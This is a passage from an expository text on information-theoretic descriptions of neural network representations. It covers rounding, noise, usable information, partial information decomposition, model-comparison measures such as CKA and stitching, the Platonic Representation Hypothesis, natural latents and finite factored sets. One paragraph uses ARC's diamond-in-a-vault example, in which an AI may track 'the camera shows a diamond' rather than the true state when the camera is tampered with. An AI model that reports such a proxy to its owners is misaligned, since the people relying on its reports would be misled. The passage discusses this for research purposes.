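Von Strauss also rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at 8 bits per coordinate, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. That is few for such coarse rounding, but 4,096 coordinates with 16 levels each allow about 10⁴⁹³² possible records at each layer. Goldfeld and colleagues also found few collisions in a much smaller image classifier. Even when they recorded only whether each neuron's activity was positive, nearly all of the 10,000 test images had unique records.

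In a wide layer, rounding each neuron's activation may merge hardly anything. Merging more requires very coarse rounding or fewer coordinates, and the choice of axes then matters even more.

### Adding noise

One can add random noise to the activations instead of rounding them. The noise makes small differences between activations unreliable. Goldfeld and colleagues built the noise into the network, so it was present during both training and analysis. On images of handwritten digits, the network averaged 50 errors in 10,000 without noise and 51 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.5 raised the average to 2,200 errors.

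Adding noise of equal strength in every direction solves the problem with rotation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in both coordinates of the square, the noisy position carries about 1.8 bits of information about the corner, however the axes are rotated. But rescaling an axis can change this amount. Suppose a layer outputs x/2 instead of x, and the next layer doubles it. Without noise, the network's output is unchanged. If the same noise is added between the two layers, however, the information falls to about 1.4 bits, because the corners are closer together along the x-axis.

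Saxe and colleagues raise this objection to noise that exists only in the analysis. They describe a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but give different values for the information. When the noise is part of the network, its scale is not arbitrary, but most networks in use have no such noise.

A noisy reading also carries information about the corner without giving a partition. Any corner of the square can produce any noisy position, though some positions are very unlikely from a given corner, so no reading rules out a corner. The meet of the corner and the reading in the lattice therefore has one block.

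### Grouping by output

We could group inputs by the network's outputs instead of its activations. For a language model, two prompts would share a block if they led to the same next-token probabilities. This is a distribution partition with the model's own output as the target, and changing coordinates inside the network does not affect it.

Grouping inputs by the model's output probabilities has two drawbacks. The partition is the same for every layer, because every layer leads to the same output, so it describes the model as a whole. It is also likely to be almost as fine as the partition by activations. Llama-3.1-8B multiplies its final 4,096 activations by a matrix with about 128,000 rows, one for each token, so different activations normally give different probabilities.

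Grouping prompts by their single most likely next token is much coarser. It puts "The capital of France is" in the same block as a prompt asking for the first name of the heiress Ms Hilton, because both are followed by "Paris". Comparing longer continuations would separate them, since the two texts continue differently. None of this requires a choice of coordinates, but someone still has to decide how many tokens ahead to compare and how large a difference in probability to ignore.

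### Limiting the decoder

Another option is to count only the information that a limited decoder can extract from a layer. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, list this among earlier approaches. Choose a set V of allowed decoders, each of which turns the activations h into probabilities for a target Y. Let H_V(Y|h) be the lowest average surprise that any of them achieves, and H_V(Y) the lowest that any achieves without seeing h. The usable information is

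I_V = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h).

If V contains every possible decoder, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. Suppose instead that V contains only linear decoders, which turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Let the target be whether x and y differ at a corner of the square. No weighted sum of x and y separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the other two corners, and the best linear decoder outputs 1/2 at every corner. The usable information is therefore zero, although x and y together determine the target.

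If the next layer adds a neuron with activity xy, the sum x + y − 2xy is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. The usable information is now 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information can't increase from one layer to the next, but usable information can, so it can show when a layer makes information easier to use.

Linear decoders give the same result after any invertible linear change of coordinates, since their weights can compensate. A nonlinear change can alter the result, as it should if later layers can't easily undo the change. The table shows how changes that the next layer reverses affect the remedies.

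| Remedy | What someone has to choose | Rotating the layer | Stretching one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Axes and step size | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Equal noise in all directions | Scale and noise level | No effect | Can change the result |
| Grouping by output | Which output, how far ahead, what tolerance | No effect | No effect |
| Linear decoder | Target and set of decoders | No effect | No effect |

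The main drawback of a linear decoder is that we have to name a target in advance. We can use it to test whether a layer makes "dog" easy to read, but not to find candidates such as "dog".

### Partial information decomposition in networks

Ehrlich and colleagues avoided arbitrary rounding by training networks whose neurons could take only eight values, so the rounding is part of the network. The rounding also makes the individual neurons meaningful, because rotating a layer before rounding would change what the network computes.

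They asked how many neurons one has to observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. If m(α) is the size of the smallest group of neurons in the PID label α, the *representational complexity* is

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(T; S),

where S stands for all the neurons, T is the correct label and Π(α) is the information in the part labelled α. C is 1 if single neurons provide everything, and equals the number of neurons if only the whole layer provides anything.

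Their digit classifier had three successive layers of five neurons each, the largest layer size for which they could compute a full PID. Over 20 training runs, its accuracy averaged 99.9% on training images and 95.1% on new ones. C fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, C also fell after an early plateau and ended close to 1, so in both networks the label became readable from fewer neurons at a time.

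The exact values depend on the PID measure, in this case shared exclusions. When the target is the xor of two neurons, each thresholded from eight levels, Ehrlich and colleagues report a C of 1.89. With two levels per neuron, C is only 1.42, which follows from the redundancy of −0.585 bits for two coins and their xor. The extra levels add no information about the target, yet they raise C by almost half a neuron. A different complexity measure that doesn't use PID fell early in training but not from layer to layer.

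Language models are far too large for a full decomposition. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, analysed pairs of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They had models from several families write 100-token responses to prompts on six kinds of task, and recorded the length of each head's output vector at each token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's next values was redundant or synergistic. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers mostly redundant. In snapshots of Pythia-1B from throughout its training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually.

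Disturbing the weights of the most synergistic quarter of attention heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than disturbing random heads did, and disturbing redundant heads lowered them least. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning also worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads, but there was no such difference with ordinary supervised training.

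These interventions show that the ranking identifies heads that matter. They are weaker evidence that the heads matter because of their synergy, since the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and may matter for other reasons. The length of a vector also discards its direction, so two opposite outputs count as the same. Rotating a head's outputs doesn't change their lengths, but stretching them along one axis can change which outputs have equal lengths.

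*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) adds that the result concerns only synergy between pairs. It also says that the original analysis used the smaller of the two mutual informations as the redundancy, whereas the original paper's methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula. Rosas is an author of both papers. Under either rule, independent sources can count as redundant.

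Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about a relevant outcome. The parts of the system are obvious for a team of separate AI agents but not inside a layer, so rotating the layer could make emergent behaviour count as non-emergent. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies PID to models that take both images and text, and these two kinds of input are also a natural division.

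Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used PID to find repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning. They generated up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers, used a separate small model to turn every step into a vector, and clustered the vectors into ten groups. They then calculated how much of a step's information about the answer was redundant with the earlier steps. This identified redundant steps with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for cosine similarity.

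Here the partition comes from distances between text embeddings, so it describes the written reasoning and not the activations of the model that produced it. The earlier steps, the current step and the answer each fall into one of ten groups, which makes 1,000 combinations to estimate from about 50 examples. With so few examples, even unrelated steps can look informative. Halder and colleagues also report that a response's repetition score correlates strongly with its length, but the score is the number of repetitive steps, and longer responses have more steps to count.

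### Belief states

Some evidence suggests that transformers organise their activations around predictions of the future. Suppose a hidden coin has a 10% chance of turning over at each step, and each report of it is wrong 20% of the time. A *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the reports so far. If we start at 50%, the probability that the coin will be heads at the next step is 43% after seeing "heads" and then "tails", and 57% after seeing "tails" and then "heads". Histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions about the future, so grouping histories by belief is closely related to grouping them into causal states.

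*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this on a transformer trained on sequences from Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states. The possible belief states for Mess3 form a fractal that can be calculated in advance. The researchers then looked for a linear projection of the network's final residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to) that matched the calculated beliefs. The projected points closely resembled the fractal.

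This result concerns a linear decoder with belief as its target. It doesn't show that histories with the same belief have the same activations, and the network may still encode everything else about the sequence. The projection also shows which beliefs are close to each other, which a partition would not record. The researchers knew the right target because they knew the process that generated the data, but nobody knows that process for ordinary text.

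### Testing a grouping by intervention

Different activations may have the same effect on the rest of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) sets out a framework of the same name for testing this by changing the activations and observing the output.

Suppose a network outputs the last digit of a + b + c, and we suspect that some part of it holds s, the last digit of a + b. To test this, we run the network on 3, 5 and 0, for which s is 8, and save that part's activations. We then run it on 1, 2 and 4, but overwrite the same part with the saved activations. If the part holds s, and the rest of the network adds c, the output should be the last digit of 8 + 4, which is 2. Without the overwriting, it would be 7. Researchers repeat this *interchange intervention* with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction.

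The test works even if the map from inputs to activations is injective. The activations for 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 may well differ, but the two sums can share a block if swapping one activation for the other doesn't change the output. The test also gives evidence that the network uses the grouping, while a successful decoder shows only that someone could read the grouping from the activations.

It needs a hypothesis to test, though, and a place to look. If s lies along a direction that no single neuron follows, researchers can search over rotations of the layer to find it, so the test no longer depends on the original axes. But if they allow every one-to-one recoding, the test becomes too easy. For example, the raw input (a, b, c) can be recoded as (a, s, c), because a and s determine b. If the input is (1, 2, 4), changing s to 8 while keeping a and c is the same as changing b to 7, and any network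 that adds correctly will then output 2. The raw input would pass the test even though nothing has been added yet. So would an injective layer of any network that gives the right answers. The test is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the recodings they search.

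## Comparing the representations of two models

To compare two models, we run both on the same inputs and extract a partition from each by the same rule, such as rounding the activations or grouping inputs by output. We then make a table with a row for each block of the first model's partition and a column for each block of the second's, and count the inputs in each cell. We can compute the join, the meet and the distance from this table. The method doesn't require the layers to have the same width or their neurons to be matched.

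### Eight images

Suppose three models process eight equally likely images, numbered 1 to 8. Model A's partition is 1234|5678. Model B makes the same split and also halves the second block, which gives 1234|56|78. Model C separates odd from even, which gives 1357|2468, so each of its blocks contains two images from each of A's blocks.

| | B: 1234 | B: 56 | B: 78 | C: 1357 | C: 2468 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
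| A: 1234 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A: 5678 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The join of A and B is B's partition, and their meet is A's. B's block always determines A's. Half the time, A's block leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about B's, so the distance between A and B is 0.5 bits. A's and C's blocks give no information about each other, so A and C are 2 bits apart.

| Pair | Entropy of join (bits) | Entropy of meet | Distance | Normalised distance |
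|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The order shows that B makes every distinction A makes, which the distance alone does not show. Any classifier that needs only A's blocks could therefore use B's instead, but one that needs B's blocks could not use A's. The partitions 12|3|4|5678 and 1|2|34|5678 are also 0.5 bits apart, but each separates a pair of images that the other merges. The two conditional entropies that add up to the distance are 0 and 0.5 bits for A and B, and 0.25 bits each for the other pair.

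A small distance also doesn't mean that few images have moved. A model that differs from A only in putting image 4 with the second group is 0.86 bits from A, which is further than B is.

### What the usual measures ignore

Researchers more often compare where inputs lie in activation space. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table for each model of the dot products between every two inputs' activations. After centring the tables, it measures how nearly proportional they are:

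CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. Nearest-neighbour overlap lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and averages the fraction they share. Model stitching feeds one model's activations through a small trained layer, the stitcher, into the later layers of another model, and tests whether the combination still performs the task.

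| Measure | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| CKA | Rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations and reflections (some versions also ignore shifts and scale) |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that preserves the order of each input's distances to the others |
| Model stitching | Any change that the stitcher can undo |
| Partition distance | Every one-to-one recoding |

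Partitions and geometry can give opposite results. Suppose the eight images show two huskies, two wolves, two sparrows and two finches, and each model has one neuron with these activities:

| Model | Husky | Wolf | Sparrow | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Shuffled | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Merged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' activities. Comparing the other two models with the reference gives:

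| Model | Normalised partition distance | CKA | Overlap of three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0 | 0.04 | 1/3 |
| Merged | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |

The shuffled model is identical to the reference by partition distance, but the merged model is not. CKA ranks them in the opposite order, with the merged model nearly identical to the reference and the shuffled model nearly unrelated to it. Squared Procrustes distance gives the same order as CKA, at 2 for the merged model and 324 for the shuffled one.

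CKA is barely affected by the merged model's failure to distinguish huskies from wolves. The partition contains no similarities between blocks, so it doesn't show that the shuffled model puts huskies next to sparrows. It also doesn't show how easily a distinction can be decoded. In the reference model, a threshold at 5 separates mammals from birds, but no single threshold does so in the shuffled model.

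### Stitching in both directions

In this example, the result of stitching depends on the stitcher. A linear stitcher from the shuffled model to the reference recovers 4% of the variance, while a sufficiently flexible one recovers all of it. A linear stitcher from the merged model recovers 99%, but no stitcher can separate huskies from wolves.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* argues that two representations are functionally similar for a task only if a good stitcher exists in each direction. This requirement parallels the partition order. For models A and B above, we can stitch from B to A without loss but not from A to B.

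Stitching can also overstate how similar two models are. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that a stitcher trained on task performance can produce activations that are far outside the second model's normal range but still give the right answers. Such stitchers failed the basic check of identifying which layers correspond in networks of the same architecture. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that can be stitched together even though they rely on different visual cues for the same task. A stitcher only needs to pass on enough information to determine the label, so its success shows little about the rest of the representation.

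### Comparing noisy representations

Some networks add noise to their activations by design, so an input has a probability distribution over positions instead of a single position. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, extend Shannon's distance to such networks by treating them as soft partitions, in which inputs can partly overlap. Let U and U′ be two independent readings of one model on the same input, and V and V′ two readings of the other. The distance is

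I(U;U′) + I(V;V′) − 2 I(U;V).

Without noise, I(U;U′) equals H(U), and the formula reduces to Shannon's. With noise, the formula compares the agreement between the models with each model's agreement with itself. Suppose two models each output the same fair bit with independent 1% errors. Shannon's distance between their outputs is 0.28 bits, but the new distance is zero because the models agree with each other as much as each agrees with itself. Unlike Shannon's distance, the new one can violate the triangle inequality.

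Murphy and colleagues tested the new distance on nine artificial representations of 64 points. Three of these arranged the points along differently shaped curves, and linear CKA did not detect the similarity among the three. The new distance ranked pairs of representations in much the same order as a comparison of classifiers trained on them.

They also compared individual dimensions across 50 image models that differed only in their random starting weights. On simple drawn shapes, single dimensions in strongly regularised models repeatedly encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size. With weaker regularisation, only size recurred clearly. For images of cars, seven kinds of dimension recurred. Three of them mixed information about the car with the camera angle, so comparing the dimensions with the data set's labels would not have revealed that consistency.

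### Learning what two representations share

The meet would describe what two representations share, but computing it requires a table of discrete blocks. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) train a network to approximate the meet in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Theirs takes two related inputs and divides each code into a common part and a unique part. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises any difference between the two common parts. It also penalises information in the unique parts more heavily than information in the common part, which pushes shared information into the common part.

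In one test, the network received pairs of computer-generated scenes that had the same object size, object shape and viewing angle but independently chosen colours for the floor, wall and object. Kleinman and colleagues then measured how much information about each property could be decoded from the codes:

| Property | Same in both scenes? | Entropy (bits) | From common code | From unique code |
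|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour | No | 3.32 | About 0 | 3.31 |
| Size | Yes | 3 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | Yes | 2 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | Yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The separation was good but not perfect, since the unique code contained some information about shape. In a second test, the two inputs were handwritten examples of the same digit, each rotated by a random amount. The common code captured the digit and the unique codes captured the rotation. A standard contrastive method, which is trained to keep only what the two inputs share, discarded the rotation.

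Kleinman and colleagues prove that the method finds the common part if the networks can represent any function. But their definition requires both inputs to give the same distribution over common codes, so rare mismatches can remove common information, as they do for the meet. In training, the penalty on differences is finite, so some mismatches are allowed, and how many depends on the size of the penalty.

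These experiments compared views of a scene, not two trained models. Using activations from two language models as inputs would raise a further problem. If both layers are injective, each layer's activations determine the whole prompt, so the common part is the entire prompt unless we restrict the networks that extract it.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, warn of a related problem with methods that transform two sets of measurements to make them as correlated as possible. Flexible transformations can create the correlation themselves. With 1,000 inputs, for instance, two large enough networks could memorise the same random number for each input and reach a correlation of 1. Testing on new inputs would reveal this. Linear transformations are less prone to this problem, but they miss shared information that only a nonlinear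 function can extract.

### Are models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their best-known test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

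Several other papers from 2026 dispute how far the convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that even unrelated representations have some similarity by chance. For CKA, this chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the layer's width and n the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. For neighbour overlap it is k/(n − 1), about 1% here, whatever the width. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates both scores further. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the search over layers. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours,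 but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with more images. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When k grew with the number of images, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on which of many similar images are closest. The trend also levelled off for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning benchmarks.

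*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The researchers connected all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that more capable models generally share more links. The trend flattened when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

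In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by ordering the measures from coarse to fine, much as one orders partitions. Two models that agree perfectly under CKA have the same nearest neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can still differ under CKA, so neighbours can converge while distances do not. Shi and colleagues also found that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour test.

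They also question the correction for CKA. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting CKA for the best-matching pair of layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but when the layers were fixed in advance, the correction didn't change the correlation's sign. That family has only three sizes, so neither figure is strong evidence. More worrying, in the BLOOMZ family, leaving out a single preprocessing step, the clipping of extreme activations, reversed the trends for both measures at middle layers. The correlation went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Whether distances converge is still open, and even the neighbour trend depends on how researchers preprocess the activations.

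High similarity also need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Trained models may still converge as they improve, but this result weakens the case for treating a high score as evidence that they represent the world in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even if models converged on the statistics of their observations, this wouldn't show that there is a single underlying reality.

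None of these studies compares partitions directly. Koepke and colleagues' result resembles two partitions that divide the same large blocks differently, such as 12|34|56|78 and 13|24|57|68. Their meet is 1234|5678, which would correspond to the broad categories.

### How many inputs, and which ones

Comparing two models on a sample can be very inaccurate when there are many blocks and few inputs. Suppose each model sorts inputs into 100 equally likely blocks, and the two partitions are independent. Their mutual information is zero, and the distance between them is 13.3 bits. But a sample of 1,000 inputs leaves most of the 10,000 possible pairs of blocks empty, so knowing one model's block seems to narrow down the other's. On average, the sample estimates are about 3.3 bits for mutual information and 6.6 bits for distance, half the true distance. With ten blocks per model, 1,000 inputs overstate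 the mutual information by only about 0.06 bits.

In the extreme case, every input has its own block and any two models look identical. Murphy and colleagues encountered this in most of their models, which separated all of the nearly 18,000 car images from one another.

Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test can detect the problem. Randomly re-pairing the two models' blocks in the 100-block example still gives about 3.3 bits of mutual information in the sample, so the original estimate is no evidence that the models share any. Dividing the distance by log n, its largest possible value for n inputs, doesn't help. *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings* (2012) notes that this makes scores from different data sets incomparable. Models A and B would score 0.17 on eight images but 0.04 on 8,000 images split in the same proportions.

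The meet is unreliable for a different reason. A single input can merge two of its blocks. Suppose two models split images into two equal groups and disagree on 1% of them. A sample of 50 images has a 61% chance of containing no disagreement, in which case the common information appears to be about 1 bit. With 500 images, a disagreement is almost certain to appear, and the estimate drops to zero. One new input can also refute a finding that one partition is finer than another.

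The choice of inputs affects the comparison even with unlimited data. Suppose one model separates cows from camels by the animal's shape, and another by whether the background is grass or sand. If half the photographs show cows on grass and the other half show camels on sand, the two partitions are identical. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the partitions are 2 bits apart.

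## Matching a model's concepts to human concepts

Two models can agree with each other and still not use human concepts. Ontology identification can be stated in terms of partitions, with a range of situations as the outcome set. A human concept such as "there is a dog in the picture" partitions these situations, and so does the model's internal state. The model's description can express the concept if and only if the concept's partition is equal to or coarser than the model's. Each of the model's blocks then lies inside one block of the concept, so a table matching the model's blocks to the concept's would translate every internal state into human terms. If C is the concept and M the model's state, the condition is H(C|M) = 0.

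This test doesn't depend on coordinates, but it is too easy to pass. Ann's three-block partition of a die's faces can express 5 of the 203 possible concepts, and a partition that separates all six faces can express all 203. A language model's activations separate nearly all prompts, so any concept that depends only on the prompt passes, even if the model is untrained.

A translation can also exist but be impractical to compute. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of Wentworth's research programme, gives the example of a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but cryptographically hard to reverse. If a model stores f(x) where a person would store x, the two partitions are identical and the mutual information is as high as it can be, but working out x from f(x) would take far too long.

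Finally, the test can't tell which of two similar concepts a model uses. Suppose, as in ARC's best-known example, that an AI guards a diamond in a vault. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" differ only if someone tampers with the camera. If the diamond is there half the time, and one situation in a million combines a missing diamond with a faked picture, the two concepts are 0.00004 bits apart. A training set of 10,000 situations has a 99% chance of containing no such case. A fine enough model partition can express both concepts, but the diamond's owners care a great deal about which one the AI reports.

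### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell add structure by dividing the observable world into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as regions of a gas. They call a variable Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in any reasonably large region, and once we know it, the molecular details of one region give us practically no information about those of a distant region. Redundancy alone would also admit the cruder variable "above or below 50 degrees", and mediation alone would admit a complete description of one region.

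If both conditions hold exactly, the natural latent is the meet of the parts. Redundancy means that each part determines Λ, so Λ can't be finer than the meet. It can't be coarser either, because any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy, including the meet. An exact natural latent therefore exists only when the parts are independent given their meet. Ann's and Ben's observations satisfy this, and their natural latent records whether the face is 1 or 2.

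The claim that mediators determine redundant variables is Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem, and it tolerates errors. Let Λ be a variable that nearly mediates between two parts, and Λ′ one that each part nearly determines:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ′|X₁) ≤ ε₁, H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε₂.

Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂.

For two parts, the proof takes two steps. Seeing X₁ leaves at most ε₁ of uncertainty about Λ′, so

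H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + ε₁.

Adding X₂ to Λ′ can only increase the information shared with X₁, so

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) ≤ ε + ε₂.

The last term is at most ε₂ because X₂ leaves no more uncertainty than that about Λ′.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, any mediating latent Bob uses determines it. The converse also holds, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and either one trivially mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. So natural latents are the only ones that Alice can be sure of translating. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other and have the same partition.

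Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which face came up more often), and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε is zero. The first batch determines its median exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. Using the larger redundancy error twice gives a bound of 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median that remains once the bias is known. Counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

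The error terms also handle the noisy bit. A fair bit and a copy that is wrong 1% of the time have no common information, but the original bit mediates exactly between the two, and the copy determines it to within 0.081 bits. The bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend merging parts. For a thousand rolls of a biased die, for instance, they treat the first 500 as one part and the rest as the other.

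But measuring error in average bits doesn't reliably distinguish "in the vault" from "on camera". Even the tighter bound in Carol's example is more than a thousand times the distance between the two. Two agents could have nearly the same latent by this standard and still disagree in every case of tampering.

### Choosing the parts

Natural latents are defined over parts of the world, not over neurons, so rotating a network's layers doesn't affect them. But they still depend on how someone divides the world into parts, which is also a choice of coordinates. Erik and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. You can tell the side from either particle's position, so that bit is redundant. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead. You can then tell the side only from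 the centre of mass, so the bit is no longer redundant.

Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because influences travel locally through space and time. He added that changing how we describe a single local patch does not affect what it shares with other patches, and that nobody has a reason to mix the states of five distant patches into one variable. Erik answered that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it, although this mixes all of them. A series of overlapping local changes can also add up to a global one. Locality seems a good guide for gases and photographs, but it is less help with concepts such as "debt" or "prime number", which have no obvious location.

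### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant's *finite factored sets* make the choice of parts explicit. A factorisation of an outcome set is a family of partitions, each with more than one block, such that picking one block from each always leaves exactly one outcome. These partitions, called factors, serve as coordinates. Two coins have four outcomes and four factorisations. Three of the factorisations have two factors each: the two coins, the first coin and the xor of both, or the second coin and the xor. The fourth has a single factor that separates every outcome. A die has 61 factorisations, 60 of which arrange its faces in a two-by-three grid.

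A factorisation also orders variables in time. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. If the factors are the two coins, each coin comes before the xor, but if they are the first coin and the xor, both of these factors come before the second coin.

Data can sometimes determine which order is right. Garrabrant's method assumes that the factors are independent and that variables are independent only when their histories share no factor. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a sensor misreports 10% of tosses, whichever way the coin lands. Then 4.5% of "heads" reports are wrong, compared with 20.6% of "tails" reports. So the error is independent of the coin but not of the report.

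The histories of the coin and the error therefore have no factor in common. The report and the error together determine the coin, so every factor in the coin's history belongs to the report's history or the error's. None belongs to the error's, so they all belong to the report's, and the coin comes before the report. By the same argument, the error also comes before the report. We get this order without using timestamps or listing the error as a separate variable in advance.

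The method fails if the coin is fair. Errors are then equally common in both kinds of report, so the error is independent of the report as well. The same argument then puts the report before the coin and leaves the error with no factors, which is impossible. The error is independent of the report only because of a coincidence in the probabilities, and the method assumes that no such coincidences occur. A finite sample also can't confirm exact independence. So data can rule out many factorisations, but only under an assumption that data can't fully check.

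### Layers of shared information

A natural latent is a single variable, but people have concepts at many levels. The procedure in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, which separates out what each subset of variables alone shares, produces a whole hierarchy. With six products from the earlier toy shop, the result might be:

| Factor | Shared by | Concept, with the factors above it |
|---|---|---|
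| A | Products 1 to 6 | Product |
| B | Products 1 to 5 | Toy |
| C | Products 1 to 3 | Toy car |
| D | Products 3 to 5 | Construction toy |

Product 3 is a LEGO car, so it has all four factors. Each product also has its own details. If each factor and each set of details takes one bit, the six descriptions contain 23 bits in total, but only 10 if shared bits are stored once.

The factors are closely related to natural latents. Once we know A, B and D, factor C is a natural latent for the first three products, because we can infer C from any one of them and they share no other information.

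To account for synergy, the procedure adds a step. For each set of variables, it looks for a variable that carries as much information as possible about the whole set but none about any smaller part of it. For two fair coins, this variable is their xor. The procedure then adds these synergistic variables to the original ones and searches for shared information as before.

This is meant to answer the objection that no single atom is enough to identify a dog. The shape of the skull and the DNA are both patterns across many atoms, and either one is enough to identify the species of an ordinary animal. "Dog" is then synergistic across the atoms within each feature and redundant across the features. That seems a good description of dogs, but the procedure is far too slow to find it, since even 100 variables have about 10³⁰ subsets.

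Ruthenis, the post's author, accepts that there is no settled measure of redundancy for many variables, but expects this not to matter much in worlds that divide neatly into abstractions. A commenter pointed out that a recent impossibility result also seems to rule out a general partial information decomposition (PID) with no negative parts. Two coins and their xor are enough to produce the contradiction, and xor-like relationships are not unusual. Neatly divided worlds might escape the result, but someone would have to define them without circular reasoning.

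The same commenter suggested leaving synergy out and defining "dog" as whatever every sufficient group of atoms reveals, even if the groups overlap. Wentworth had considered a similar condition, in which most random samples of 2% of the atoms would be enough. But a secret shared among the atoms could satisfy that condition too, with any 2% of them revealing it and any smaller group revealing nothing.

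### Condensation

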